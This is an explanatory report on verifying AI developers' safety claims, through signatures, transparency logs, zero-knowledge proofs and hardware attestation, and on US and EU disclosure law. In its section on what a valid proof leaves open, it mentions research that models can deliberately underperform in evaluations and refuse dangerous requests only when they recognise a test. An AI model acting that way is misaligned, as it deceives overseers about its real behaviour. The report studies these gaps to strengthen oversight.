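As of 2025, Meiklejohn and colleagues had released their signing library and were working to integrate it into model collections. They suggested that a collection could sign models by default when publishers upload them, verify the signatures and mark the models as verified. Downloaders could then repeat the check. But unless download tools check signatures automatically, an unsigned model will work just as well as a signed one.

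A signature does not show how the publisher trained the model, so Meiklejohn and colleagues also propose a commitment to the training data. With it, a developer could later prove that a particular item was or wasn't in the committed set without revealing the rest. The commitment would not prove that the developer trained the model on that set, and the cryptographic proofs that could show this still require too much computation to be practical for large models.

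### Who could refuse an unlogged safety report

There is no established log of this kind for AI safety documents, although a developer or standards group may be experimenting with one. A log built on the IETF's SCITT design could hold them, but in 2025 Meiklejohn and colleagues described the design as early-stage and unsuitable for production use.

A public log for AI safety reports would mainly lack an equivalent of the browser, which rejects unlogged certificates. No software refuses to run an AI model because its safety report is unlogged, so an institution would have to enforce logging. A regulator could reject filings without an inclusion proof, or a large buyer could make the proof a condition of payment. Like Google in 2015, either could begin with a narrow category, such as system cards for new models, before extending the rule.

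An archive has less power but doesn't need the developers' permission. Educated Guesswork notes that a log can collect certificates from authorities that refuse to submit them. An archive could similarly download every public framework and system card each day and log their hashes. Those records would have shown, to within a day, when Meta replaced version 1.1. The archive would not cover confidential filings or assurances to individual customers.

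Refusal would also be more disruptive than it was with Symantec. A website could replace its Symantec certificate with one from any other trusted authority and work as before. A hospital that has built its software around one developer's model can't replace the model so easily, so it may end up accepting an unlogged report.

Safety reports also have no equivalent of the domain owner. Google knew that the certificate for google.com was wrong because Google had never ordered it. If a developer logs a report that says 2 of 400 attacks succeeded when the true number was 12, a hospital has no independent way to know that. The testers who counted the attacks would know, but their contracts may not let them speak.

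Certificate authorities still face demands for audits after more than a decade of logging. In June 2026, Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* announced tighter requirements for the documents in which authorities describe their practices and for independent checks on their controls. The logs show which certificates an authority issued, but Mozilla also wants to know whether the authority follows its stated policy.

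## Experiments that tie a test result to a particular model

A public log can preserve a developer's claim that 12 of 400 attacks succeeded, but it can't show that anyone ran the test, or on which model. Researchers have built prototypes that can prove that a model with a particular hash produced a particular score on a given set of test inputs. If the service a customer uses also proves that it runs a model with the same hash, the customer can confirm that the score applies to that model without trusting the developer.

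The two main ways to prove such a statement are zero-knowledge proofs, which readers can check with mathematics alone, and hardware attestation, which requires readers to trust the manufacturer of the chip that signs the result.

### What the developer holds and what the reader sees

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, set out how to apply zero-knowledge proofs to test scores. The developer keeps the model's weights W secret and publishes their hash, H(W). For each test input x it produces an answer y and a proof that a model whose weights hash to H(W) gives y for x. One further proof can show that all the individual proofs are valid and that the answers add up to the stated score. The developer then publishes only

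(H(W), score, combined proof)

To produce the proof, the developer needs the weights, every intermediate value of the computation and a large file called a proving key. To check it, the reader needs the proof, the hash, the test inputs and a small verification key. For a tiny language model that South and colleagues tested, the proving key was 219 gigabytes and the verification key about 4 kilobytes. The proof hides the model's weights but not its general design.

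The developer also has to see the test questions, because it runs the computation. An outside tester therefore can't use this method with questions it wants to keep secret and reuse.

### From arithmetic to a proof

A model computes its answer through a very large number of multiplications and additions and a few other operations. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which the developer writes the values from this computation in a grid and proves that the grid obeys certain rules. A rule can require that two cells be equal, that the cells in a row satisfy an equation, or that they match an entry in a fixed table. The tables handle functions such as exponentials, which are awkward to write as equations.

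Division shows how such a rule works. The system handles only whole numbers. To show that 17 divided by 5, rounded down, is 3, the developer supplies the remainder, 2, and the proof checks that

17 = 3 × 5 + 2

and that the remainder is at least 0 and less than 5. Without the second check, the developer could claim that the answer is 2, because 17 = 2 × 5 + 7 is also true.

The numbers also wrap around when they reach a certain prime, like the hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. The system in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime of about 2.1 billion. Wrapping can make a false sum look true, so a cheating developer might alter the computation and still pass. Solberg therefore adds limits to every step to keep the values below the prime.

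The developer encodes the grid as polynomials, commits to them, and then has to give their values at random points, so readers don't have to check every cell. It derives the points from a hash of the commitment so that it can't choose them. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If the degree is about a million (2²⁰) and there are 2¹²⁴ possible points, a false polynomial passes with a probability of at most 1 in 2¹⁰⁴.

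Proving takes more computation as models grow, because every operation adds rules. A language model also runs again for each token it writes, and its attention mechanism, which relates each token to the earlier ones, requires more computation as the text gets longer. Checking a proof still takes comparatively little computation.

### The first proofs of test results

South and colleagues timed single runs of several small models.

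| Model | Parameters | Rules in the proof | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 19,800 | 35,840 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s |
| Image generator | 1.1 million | 2.0 million | 142 s | 0.42 s |
| Language model (nanoGPT) | 250,000 | 9.4 million | 2,781 s | 2.69 s |

The language model had a quarter as many parameters as the image generator but took about twenty times as long, because it performs more operations with each parameter. Each proof covers one token, so proving 200-token answers to the invented report's 400 attacks would take 80,000 proofs, or about seven years on one machine. A developer can answer users immediately and prove the answers later, working on many tokens in parallel, but South and colleagues acknowledged that their system was too slow for frontier models.

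ZkAudit, a system by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, starts earlier, with the model's training. A developer publishes hashes of its training data and final weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can then ask the developer to compute any agreed function of the data and weights and prove that the result is correct. The function could compute a test score or check for copyrighted images in the training data.

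Researchers tested ZkAudit on image classifiers and a simple film recommender. Proving one training step on one image took up to 328 seconds, and checking the proof took about a hundredth of a second. A copyright check on a set of flower photographs cost $108. To show how changes to the recommender's inputs or settings would alter its recommendations, they had to prove the training twice, which cost $8,456. The proofs don't show whether the training data was good, so a developer could poison its own data and still produce a valid proof that it trained on that data.

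### Proofs for models with billions of parameters

Proving has since become much faster. The table lists some results from Solberg and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The times come from different hardware and text lengths, so they show what is feasible but not which method is best.

| System | Model | Computation proved | Time | Hides the weights? |
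|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | One run | About 22 s | Yes |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | One run | 388 s | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters | 1,024 tokens | About 9 s, in batches of 24 | Yes |

Sable needs one graphics processor (GPU) and takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a text as to compute it. Solberg estimates the cost at 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. Proving 400 attacks of that length would cost a developer about $26 at that price and take a little over ten hours. As recently as April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* called proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters "computationally prohibitive".

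However, Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each reveals a little about the computation, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. The system therefore suits models whose weights are already public. A proof for 4,096 tokens is also large, at 135 mebibytes, and takes 19 seconds to check.

FlashProve, which Anthropic developed, hides the weights. Its largest test was on Llama 4 Maverick, the model in the leaderboard dispute. That model uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for any one token. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof checks a single token by default, the one the model scores highest after a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply against a looser rule. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and it accepts a reply that the provider cut short. Solberg's work competes with FlashProve, so the comparison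 calls for some caution, but Solberg also credits FlashProve with smaller proofs and a machine-checked security argument.

Proving time doesn't always rise in proportion to model size. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving 16 tokens took 104 seconds for the small version of GPT-2, 222 for the medium and 526 for the large. But in *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which concerns proofs of training, a model with 104 times as many parameters as another took only 8.3 times as long, not counting the time to commit to its weights. Those tests used 512 tokens, and on models with a little over a billion parameters, one part of the attention mechanism took more than half of the proving time. The time for that part depends more on the length of the text than on the total number of parameters.

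Developers can save time by proving only part of a model's computation. *Towards Verifiable AI* describes a method that takes milliseconds and reveals only the values along a path through the network, but its proofs include some of the model's weights. Some commercial claims are hard to assess. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the start-up Attestable announced in August 2026 that it had made zero-knowledge proofs of inference practical, but it labelled its own benchmarks as alpha results.

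### Making inference repeatable

All of these proofs require the model's computation to have one exact result, and in ordinary AI services it doesn't. Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100 and rounds, it gets 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it first adds the two small numbers to get 0.8, then adds 100, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Solberg notes that the order depends on the software and on how many requests the machine handles together. If a tiny difference changes one token, every token after it can change too.

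Integers don't have this problem, because their sum is the same in any order. Sable and FlashProve therefore replace the model with a version that uses only integers. Sable also fixes the random choices by deriving them from a number the customer supplies. These changes can make inference repeatable, but they also alter the model slightly. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B agrees with the original on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. The integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals in tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

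Those scores don't show whether the integer version refuses dangerous requests as often as the original. A developer that tests one version and serves the other recreates the mismatch the proof was meant to rule out. To avoid this, it would have to serve the integer version to customers too.

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, tries to prove what a normal service runs, rounding errors included. The provider records the computation, and the proof checks a random sample of its steps, allowing each one a small error. If a share σ of the computation is wrong, k samples catch it with probability

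1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ

Checking ten samples would catch a provider 99.9% of the time if half its work is wrong, but only about 10% of the time if 1% is wrong. A dishonest provider can also discard failed proofs and try again. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts, so each of three groups of steps needs 105 samples to catch a provider that gets half the steps in that group wrong. At these default settings, a provider that gets just under half the work wrong can still pass. Lowering that limit from half the work to a tenth makes the proof take about 6.6 times the resources.

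Song, an independent researcher, published this as a preprint. The complete proof described in its summary is for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and took 450 seconds, so the approach is much less tested on large models than the integer methods are.

### A test result signed by a chip

Trusted hardware avoids most of this mathematics. Many processors can run a program in an *enclave*, an area of memory that the machine's owner can't read or alter. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses an enclave to test a model for a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other.

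1. The enclave starts from a published software image and creates a fresh encryption key.
2. The chip hashes the software and signs the hash together with the new key. It signs with a secret key of its own, which nobody is supposed to be able to extract.
3. The developer and the auditor check the signature with the manufacturer's public key, and compare the software's hash with that of the published image, which anyone can rebuild.
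4. The developer encrypts its model for the enclave, and the auditor does the same with its test questions and scoring program. Neither sees the other's files.
5. The enclave hashes the model, the questions and the program, and runs the test.
6. The chip signs a statement that joins those hashes to the score, and the enclave publishes it in a transparency log.

A customer can later use the model in another enclave, which starts only if the model's hash matches the one in the log. The chip then signs each answer together with the prompt, the model's hash and the test score. Because the developer never sees the questions, an auditor can reuse them for the next model.

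Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, giving it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclave used an ordinary processor with little memory, so they had to compress the model to 4 bits per weight. The compressed model generated 1.84 tokens per second and scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 202 tokens per second and 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU.

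With the enclave, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on the GPU, or about 48 times as much. The paper gives the ratio as 21.7, but by its own prices that figure is for the same processor without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with built-in enclaves to reduce the overhead to as little as five times, but they wrote in 2025 that this technology did not yet support several GPUs working together, which the largest models need.

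Most of the extra time comes from the slow processor, not from signing. In *Laminator*, Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) measured hashing and signing separately, using Intel's SGX enclaves and models with between 12,290 and 14.7 million parameters. Signing an accuracy score added at most 0.35% to the time the same test took in an enclave without a signature. Signing a single answer added between 39% and 3,955%, because the chip needs about 30 milliseconds to produce a signature and the smallest model answers in less than one. A provider can avoid much of this delay by having the chip certify an ordinary signing key once, then signing each answer with that key.

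### Who must be trusted

| | Zero-knowledge proof | Hardware attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Readers must trust | The cryptography and the proof software | The chip's manufacturer and the software in the enclave |
| Developer sees the test questions | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Largest language model in the works above | 401 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
| Main extra cost | Proving takes tens of times as long as computing, or more | Slow processors and limited memory |

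Schnabl and colleagues' prototype requires people to trust Amazon, while Laminator requires them to trust Intel and anyone who vouches for the quality of the test data. Researchers have published attacks, including physical ones, on this kind of hardware. An attacker who extracts a chip's signing key can sign a score for a test that never took place. This risk matters more for audits than for most uses, because the developer may own the machine and would gain from a false score.

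Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on chips from several manufacturers, so readers can choose which signature to trust. But the developer then has to load its weights into every type of enclave, and a flaw in any of them could expose the weights.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for audits on demand, cryptographic checks on a sample of results for large volumes of requests, and trusted hardware where readers are willing to trust it. That division still makes sense, because a regulator could demand a proof for each of the few hundred test answers used to decide whether to release a model, while the provider proves only a sample of its millions of everyday answers.

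### Identity hashes, recorded tests and escrow

A 2026 proposal combines these tools in three steps. The developer would publish an identity hash for every snapshot it deploys, as part of the model's name. It would run the tests for its system card on trusted hardware, which would record the full transcripts and hashes of the inputs. Finally, it would place a copy of the model in escrow and release it on a schedule fixed in advance, so that anyone could repeat the tests. Before the release, zero-knowledge proofs could show that the hashed model produced particular answers.

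Developers could take the first step now, as Replicate already does for the models it hosts. But a published hash doesn't show which model produced the answers customers receive unless a proof or a chip connects the two. The proposal also assumes that inference is repeatable. If it isn't, an outsider who reruns a test and gets a different answer can't tell whether the model was swapped or the difference came from rounding. And compressing a model changes its hash, so a product served in several versions would need several hashes, each with its own tests.

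The second step would prevent a developer from editing a transcript or dropping bad answers from a recorded run. It can't reveal runs that took place elsewhere, so it works best with a numbered list of test plans. Some transcripts would contain dangerous instructions, so the developer would have to publish only their hashes and show the text to a regulator. Human attackers could work through the enclave too, but a person often has to judge whether an attack succeeded, and the chip's signature doesn't show whether that judgement is right.

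Escrow would give outsiders a copy of the released model to run themselves, as LMArena had with Llama 4. The proposal suggests withholding access until public models are at least as capable as the escrowed one in every area of risk the developer tracks. Somebody would have to decide when that had happened, and the developer might disagree. The escrow holder would also become a target for thieves. If it held only an encrypted copy, it could not hash the weights itself, so an enclave or a proof would have to confirm that the encrypted file contained the right model.

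Even if escrow works perfectly, it comes too late to protect the first customers. A hospital might learn in 2029 that a report from 2026 was false. The prospect of exposure could still deter a developer from lying, provided the developer expects to be in business and liable when the model is released from escrow.

### What a valid proof leaves open

South and colleagues write that a proof is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". If the 400 attacks were weak, perhaps because the developer chose the easiest of several sets, even a valid proof shows only that the model resisted 388 of them.

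The test can mislead even if it was chosen fairly. Schnabl and colleagues cite research showing that language models can deliberately underperform in evaluations. If a model refuses a dangerous request when it recognises a test but answers the same request from a customer, its hash is the same both times because its weights haven't changed. Secret questions make it harder for a developer to train a model on the test, but the model may still recognise that a question looks like part of a test.

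The hash also covers only what the developer included. Suppose 30% of attacks succeed against the bare model and 3% succeed when a filter checks its answers. A proof of the 3% figure has to include the filter, and a hash of the weights alone will not change if the provider later switches the filter off. Song's design commits the provider to its hidden prompts, number formats and sampling rules as well as its weights. But it leaves separate models that screen answers outside the main commitment, so each would need its own hash and proofs.

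Schnabl and colleagues' system has a related weakness. When a model is too big for the enclave, the developer can test a compressed copy, and the chip will certify that the copy came from the original. The developer could then deploy the original and report the copy's score. The certificate would be accurate, but it wouldn't show that the two models behave alike, which they must for the copy's safety result to apply to the original.

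Finally, a provider can prove a score for one model and answer customers with another. Proving that the tested model produced every answer would prevent this but takes a lot of computation. South and colleagues suggest that customers challenge the provider to prove some of its answers afterwards. Suppose a provider sends a fifth of requests to a cheaper model, a substitution that statistical tests can miss. If it can't predict which answers customers will challenge, 14 random challenges will include at least one substituted answer about 96% of the time. The provider can't prove such an answer unless the tested model would have given the same one.

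## What the law requires developers to tell whom

The main AI safety laws each require developers to produce documents that give one account to the public and another to an authority. They don't require proofs, logs or commitments, which work only if a developer agrees to use them. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later.

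### Four laws compared

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | Safety framework; report on each model | Same as California | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training data; summaries of framework and model reports, where necessary |
| What the authority gets | Quarterly summary of risk from internal use; serious incidents within 15 days | Same summary; incidents within 72 hours; statement of ownership | Same as New York, plus the redacted audit report | Full framework and model reports; serious incidents |
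| Must the two agree? | No express rule, but a ban on misleading statements | Same | Same | No express rule, but fines for misleading answers to formal requests |
| How changes are notified | New framework and a justification within 30 days | Same | Same | Changelog to the AI Office |
| Who can compare | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | The auditor; in part, the state | AI Office |
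| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Illinois entries follow the text the state Senate passed, which may differ in detail from the final law. The penalties are from the law as signed, as reported in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

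### California

California places most duties on "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework and comply with it. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, which they can do in a system card.

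The confidential filing on internal use would have been public under an earlier version of the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes legislators made to meet opponents' concerns. They removed assessments of internally used models from the public disclosures and instead required confidential summaries to be sent to the Office of Emergency Services. They also dropped the independent audits due to start in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and exempted some false statements made in good faith.

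The law doesn't expressly require the public and confidential accounts to agree, but it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a large developer's compliance with its framework. The ban isn't limited to published documents, so on its face it also covers a filing, a sales presentation or an interview. If a developer gives two contradictory figures for the same test, at least one is false, and the other document helps to prove it. The ban doesn't apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

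The ban on misleading statements has two significant gaps. First, it covers only catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon. If the 400 attacks in the invented report tried to make a model recommend wrong drug doses, the ban probably wouldn't cover telling the hospital that 2 succeeded instead of 12. Second, the ban applies to smaller frontier developers, but the penalty clause names only large ones.

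A developer may redact a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and must itself keep the unredacted information for five years. If the developer also published a salted cryptographic commitment to the original on the same day as the redacted version, the Attorney General could check years later that nobody had altered the original.

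The redaction rule is also easy to avoid, because the law requires only *summaries* of risk assessments. The developer in the invented report would have to explain blacking out the sixth paragraph, but it could leave that paragraph out of a summary without explanation. The summary might still be misleading, but readers would see no sign that anything was missing.

The incident-reporting rules have a similar weakness, because late amendments to SB 53 narrowed several categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Losing control of a model, for example, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the OpenAI hack, and that Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote it, considers this a mistake.

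### The European Union

The AI Act itself requires little public disclosure about safety. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs to this group.

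Under the code of practice, a developer that signs the safety chapter gives the AI Office its framework within five business days of confirming it, and normally delivers a report on each model by the time of release. When the developer updates the framework, it adds a changelog explaining how and why it changed. Anything the developer publishes is a summarised version of these documents, so the code comes closest to requiring that the public and confidential accounts agree, although only the AI Office can check whether they do.

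Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary. In 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A developer that doesn't sign must still obey the EU AI Act but can show compliance in its own way.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can fine a developer for breaking the Act or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. The power to test matters most for consistency because it lets the Commission check whether a developer's disclosures are true. California's Office of Emergency Services can compare a developer's documents with each other, but SB 53 gives it no power to test the model.

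### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, notes that the amendments brought the law closer to California's. They also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

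Much of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's wording, including the ban on misleading statements, the good-faith exception and the rules on redaction. Some differences could still affect consistency. For example, New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, so a text that satisfies California might be too thin for New York. A developer that wrote a fuller version for New York would also have to publish it, so anyone could compare the two.

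New York's secrecy provisions seem to contain a drafting error. They exempt reports on internal use from the state's public-records law if developers file them under section 1421, but section 1422 is the section that requires developers to file them. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislators intended, but until the error is corrected, a journalist could reasonably ask for the filings.

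The act that Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026 is the first in any state to require a yearly independent audit of large developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits begin in 2028. The Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the auditor see the unredacted originals of everything the developer publishes under the act. The audit covers the whole section that requires the public reports and confidential summaries and bans misleading statements, so an auditor would have good reason to compare the reports with the summaries.

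State officials may see less than the auditor. The Senate's text gives the emergency-management agency and the Attorney General access to the audit report "with redactions", although another clause provides for them to hold unredacted copies. If the first clause governs, the auditor, a private firm hired by the developer, will be the only outsider entitled to the full comparison.

SB 813, a California bill proposed in 2025, would let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certification would help a developer defend itself in lawsuits over harm. AB 1405, proposed in California the same year, would set up a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Neither bill would itself require a developer to undergo an audit or publish a new safety document.

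### Statements to customers

The false drug-dose figure would fall under consumer-protection law, which covers ordinary risks as well as catastrophes. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. Under a policy the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted in 1983, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decision. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

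The FTC has applied the rule to AI test results. In 2025 it accused Workado, which sold software for detecting machine-written text, of advertising 98% accuracy when independent tests on general writing found 53%. The FTC said the company had trained the model mainly on academic writing. A safety score could similarly mislead a hospital if it came from a different version of the model than the one the hospital receives.

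The FTC's remedies are limited, however. For a first deception, it usually obtains an order to stop, not a fine. A company that breaks the order can face penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) ended the agency's main way of recovering customers' money through the courts. State attorneys general enforce similar laws, some with stronger remedies. A customer can also sue for misrepresentation if it relied on a false statement when signing a contract.

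Reuters reported on 30 September 2026 that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide investigation (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*). The investigation is not an accusation, and companies' answers in such investigations are normally confidential. The FTC could ask a developer for both its customer assurances and its regulatory filings, which no customer can do.

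### Statements to investors

The main US rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, prohibits untrue statements of material fact and half-truths in connection with buying or selling securities. It also applies to private companies. In 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged the founder of Nate, a shopping start-up, with telling investors that AI completed purchases that contract workers were in fact making by hand.

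These rules can also cover safety claims. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in 2018, Boeing assured the public that the aircraft was safe, although an internal review had found a safety problem in its flight-control software. Boeing neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings, but paid $200 million in 2022 to settle the agency's claim that it had misled investors. By comparison, the maximum penalty for one violation of California's SB 53 is $1 million.

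Securities law makes it harder to punish silence than misleading statements. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a pure omission does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements. A developer that tells investors nothing about its jailbreak tests therefore faces less legal risk than one that reports only the best of twenty results. The rules are stricter for a public offering. Investors can sue if the registration statement leaves out a material fact that the law required it to include, without proving that the company intended to deceive them.

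A company planning an offering can submit draft documents to the SEC confidentially, but it must publish them at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. Until then, outsiders can't compare the risks it plans to describe to investors with those in its system cards. Anyone can make that comparison for Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which are listed, but their annual reports cover the whole business and rarely discuss tests of a single model. Regulation FD, the rule against selective disclosure to market professionals, doesn't cover what a company tells its regulators.

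### How conflicting accounts could survive

A developer could comply with all of these rules and still give its readers incompatible impressions. Suppose it publishes a safety report on a model with filters, while its own researchers use the same model without them. The confidential summary that California requires covers this internal use. The public report might describe low risk and the summary high risk, even if every sentence in both is true. Only the Office of Emergency Services would have both documents, and the law doesn't require it to compare them. The office's annual reports to the legislature and the governor, due from January 2027, cover serious incidents in anonymous, aggregated form and don't cover the internal-use summaries.

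Developers may also not have to report some changes to a deployed system. California requires a new report when a developer substantially modifies a *model*, and each developer explains in its own framework how it decides which modifications are substantial. The law defines a model by its training, so switching off a separate filter may not count as modifying the model, even if the share of successful attacks rises from 3% to 30%.

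The 30-day period creates another gap. A developer could weaken its framework on 1 March, release a model under the weaker version on 2 March, and wait until the end of the month to publish the new text and the reason for the change. A court might decide that the developer had to follow the published version until then, but the law doesn't expressly say so.

Authorities could find contradictions between filings by exchanging them, but their powers to do so differ. New York's office may send incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities". California's law expressly permits its officials to pass on incident reports and employees' reports but does not mention internal-use summaries. New York could therefore send its summary to California officials to compare with their own, but the legal basis for California to send its summary to New York is less certain. The EU's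 AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under an agreement that protects the information.

Comparing hashes wouldn't avoid the problem, because each authority asks for a different document and the hashes would differ even if every sentence were honest. It would help if developers filed the same annex everywhere, with the main test results and the exact model snapshot, and attached whatever else each law requires. Two authorities could then compare hashes of the annex without exchanging its contents.

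### A duty to itemise changes

SB 53 requires "a justification" for a material modification, but a developer can give a single justification for dozens of changes. "We have updated our thresholds to reflect current science" might justify a whole revision without telling readers that one threshold rose, another disappeared and a third moved to a different document. The European code's requirement is better because the changelog must explain how and why the framework changed. However, the code doesn't specify how finely developers must separate the changes, and the AI Office may be the changelog's only reader.

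Zhu's proposal for a list of every material change could become a short amendment to these laws. For each change, the developer would publish

- the old and the new wording;
- what changed, such as the scope, the threshold, the strength of the promise or the consequence;
- the new location, if the promise has moved to another document;
- the reason.

The developer would also have to keep every earlier version at a permanent address and publish a redline, so that readers could find any change missing from the list. The entry on Microsoft's framework reviews, for example, would have shown the old six-month interval beside the new twelve-month one.

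Listing the material changes should be manageable. The eight revisions in Zhu's main table averaged 49, and a company that deliberately changes its safety policy ought to know what it is changing. Disputes about what counts as material would remain, and a developer might list many trivial edits to hide an important one. Requiring developers to list weakened and removed promises first would make that harder, but it would also lead to more arguments about which changes are weakenings.

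California's legislature could add the duty to SB 53. Ziosi (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify* that early choices, including how detailed frameworks are, will shape how California manages AI risk for years. Until the law changes, the Attorney General could publish guidance on what counts as an adequate justification, although guidance would carry less weight in court than a statute.

### Secrecy and cost

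One argument against broader disclosure is that rivals or attackers could learn from it. A list of changed security measures may reveal which ones a developer has abandoned, and each additional office that holds a full report gives thieves another place to steal it from. Companies also have some constitutional protection under *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it discloses trade secrets after promising to keep them confidential. These are good reasons to keep attack methods and security details out of public documents, but weaker reasons to hide the fact that a published promise has changed, because anyone who saved the old page can already discover that.

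Another objection is that reporting could become a formality, as Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns. Large developers must file a summary every quarter even if nothing has changed, unless they set another reasonable schedule, and the paperwork may bury the important information. The warning also applies to itemised lists, which would be useless if nobody read them. But a regulator can find weakened promises more quickly in a list of 49 changes than by comparing two long policies.

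A list costs little for companies with revenue above $500 million. Conflicting state rules could cost them more, but the three states have mostly avoided conflicts by copying one another's definitions. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

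### Free speech

The most serious legal objection to requiring disclosure is that the US Constitution limits the government's power to make companies speak. Courts are lenient when the required statement is what the Supreme Court called "purely factual and uncontroversial" in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). In that case, the Court allowed Ohio to make lawyers who advertised "no fee unless you win" disclose that clients might still owe costs. A federal appeals court used similar reasoning in *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019) to let a city require phone shops to post a notice about radiation guidelines.

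Courts have not extended that leniency to every disclosure law. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that made pregnancy clinics advertise state services, including abortion, even if the clinics opposed it. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), an appeals court held that the government could not make companies state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'", a reference to minerals that finance war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

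Two 2024 decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, are closer to SB 53. *X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a state law that required social networks to report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and similar content. The court found that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it forced companies to take positions on controversial subjects. *NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned a duty to assess the risk that online services would expose children to harmful material. The court again sided with the companies, even though they would have given those assessments to the state in confidence.

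A developer could argue that SB 53 likewise forces it to express an opinion, since whether a model poses a "catastrophic risk" is a matter of judgement. California could reply that the two 2024 cases concerned companies' views about other people's lawful speech, while SB 53 concerns tests of the company's own product, and that developers choose their own thresholds and methods. The state's reply seems stronger for test results than for predictions of disaster, but no court appears to have decided the question. xAI has already made free-speech arguments against another California law, AB 2013, in a lawsuit it filed in December 2025. That law requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

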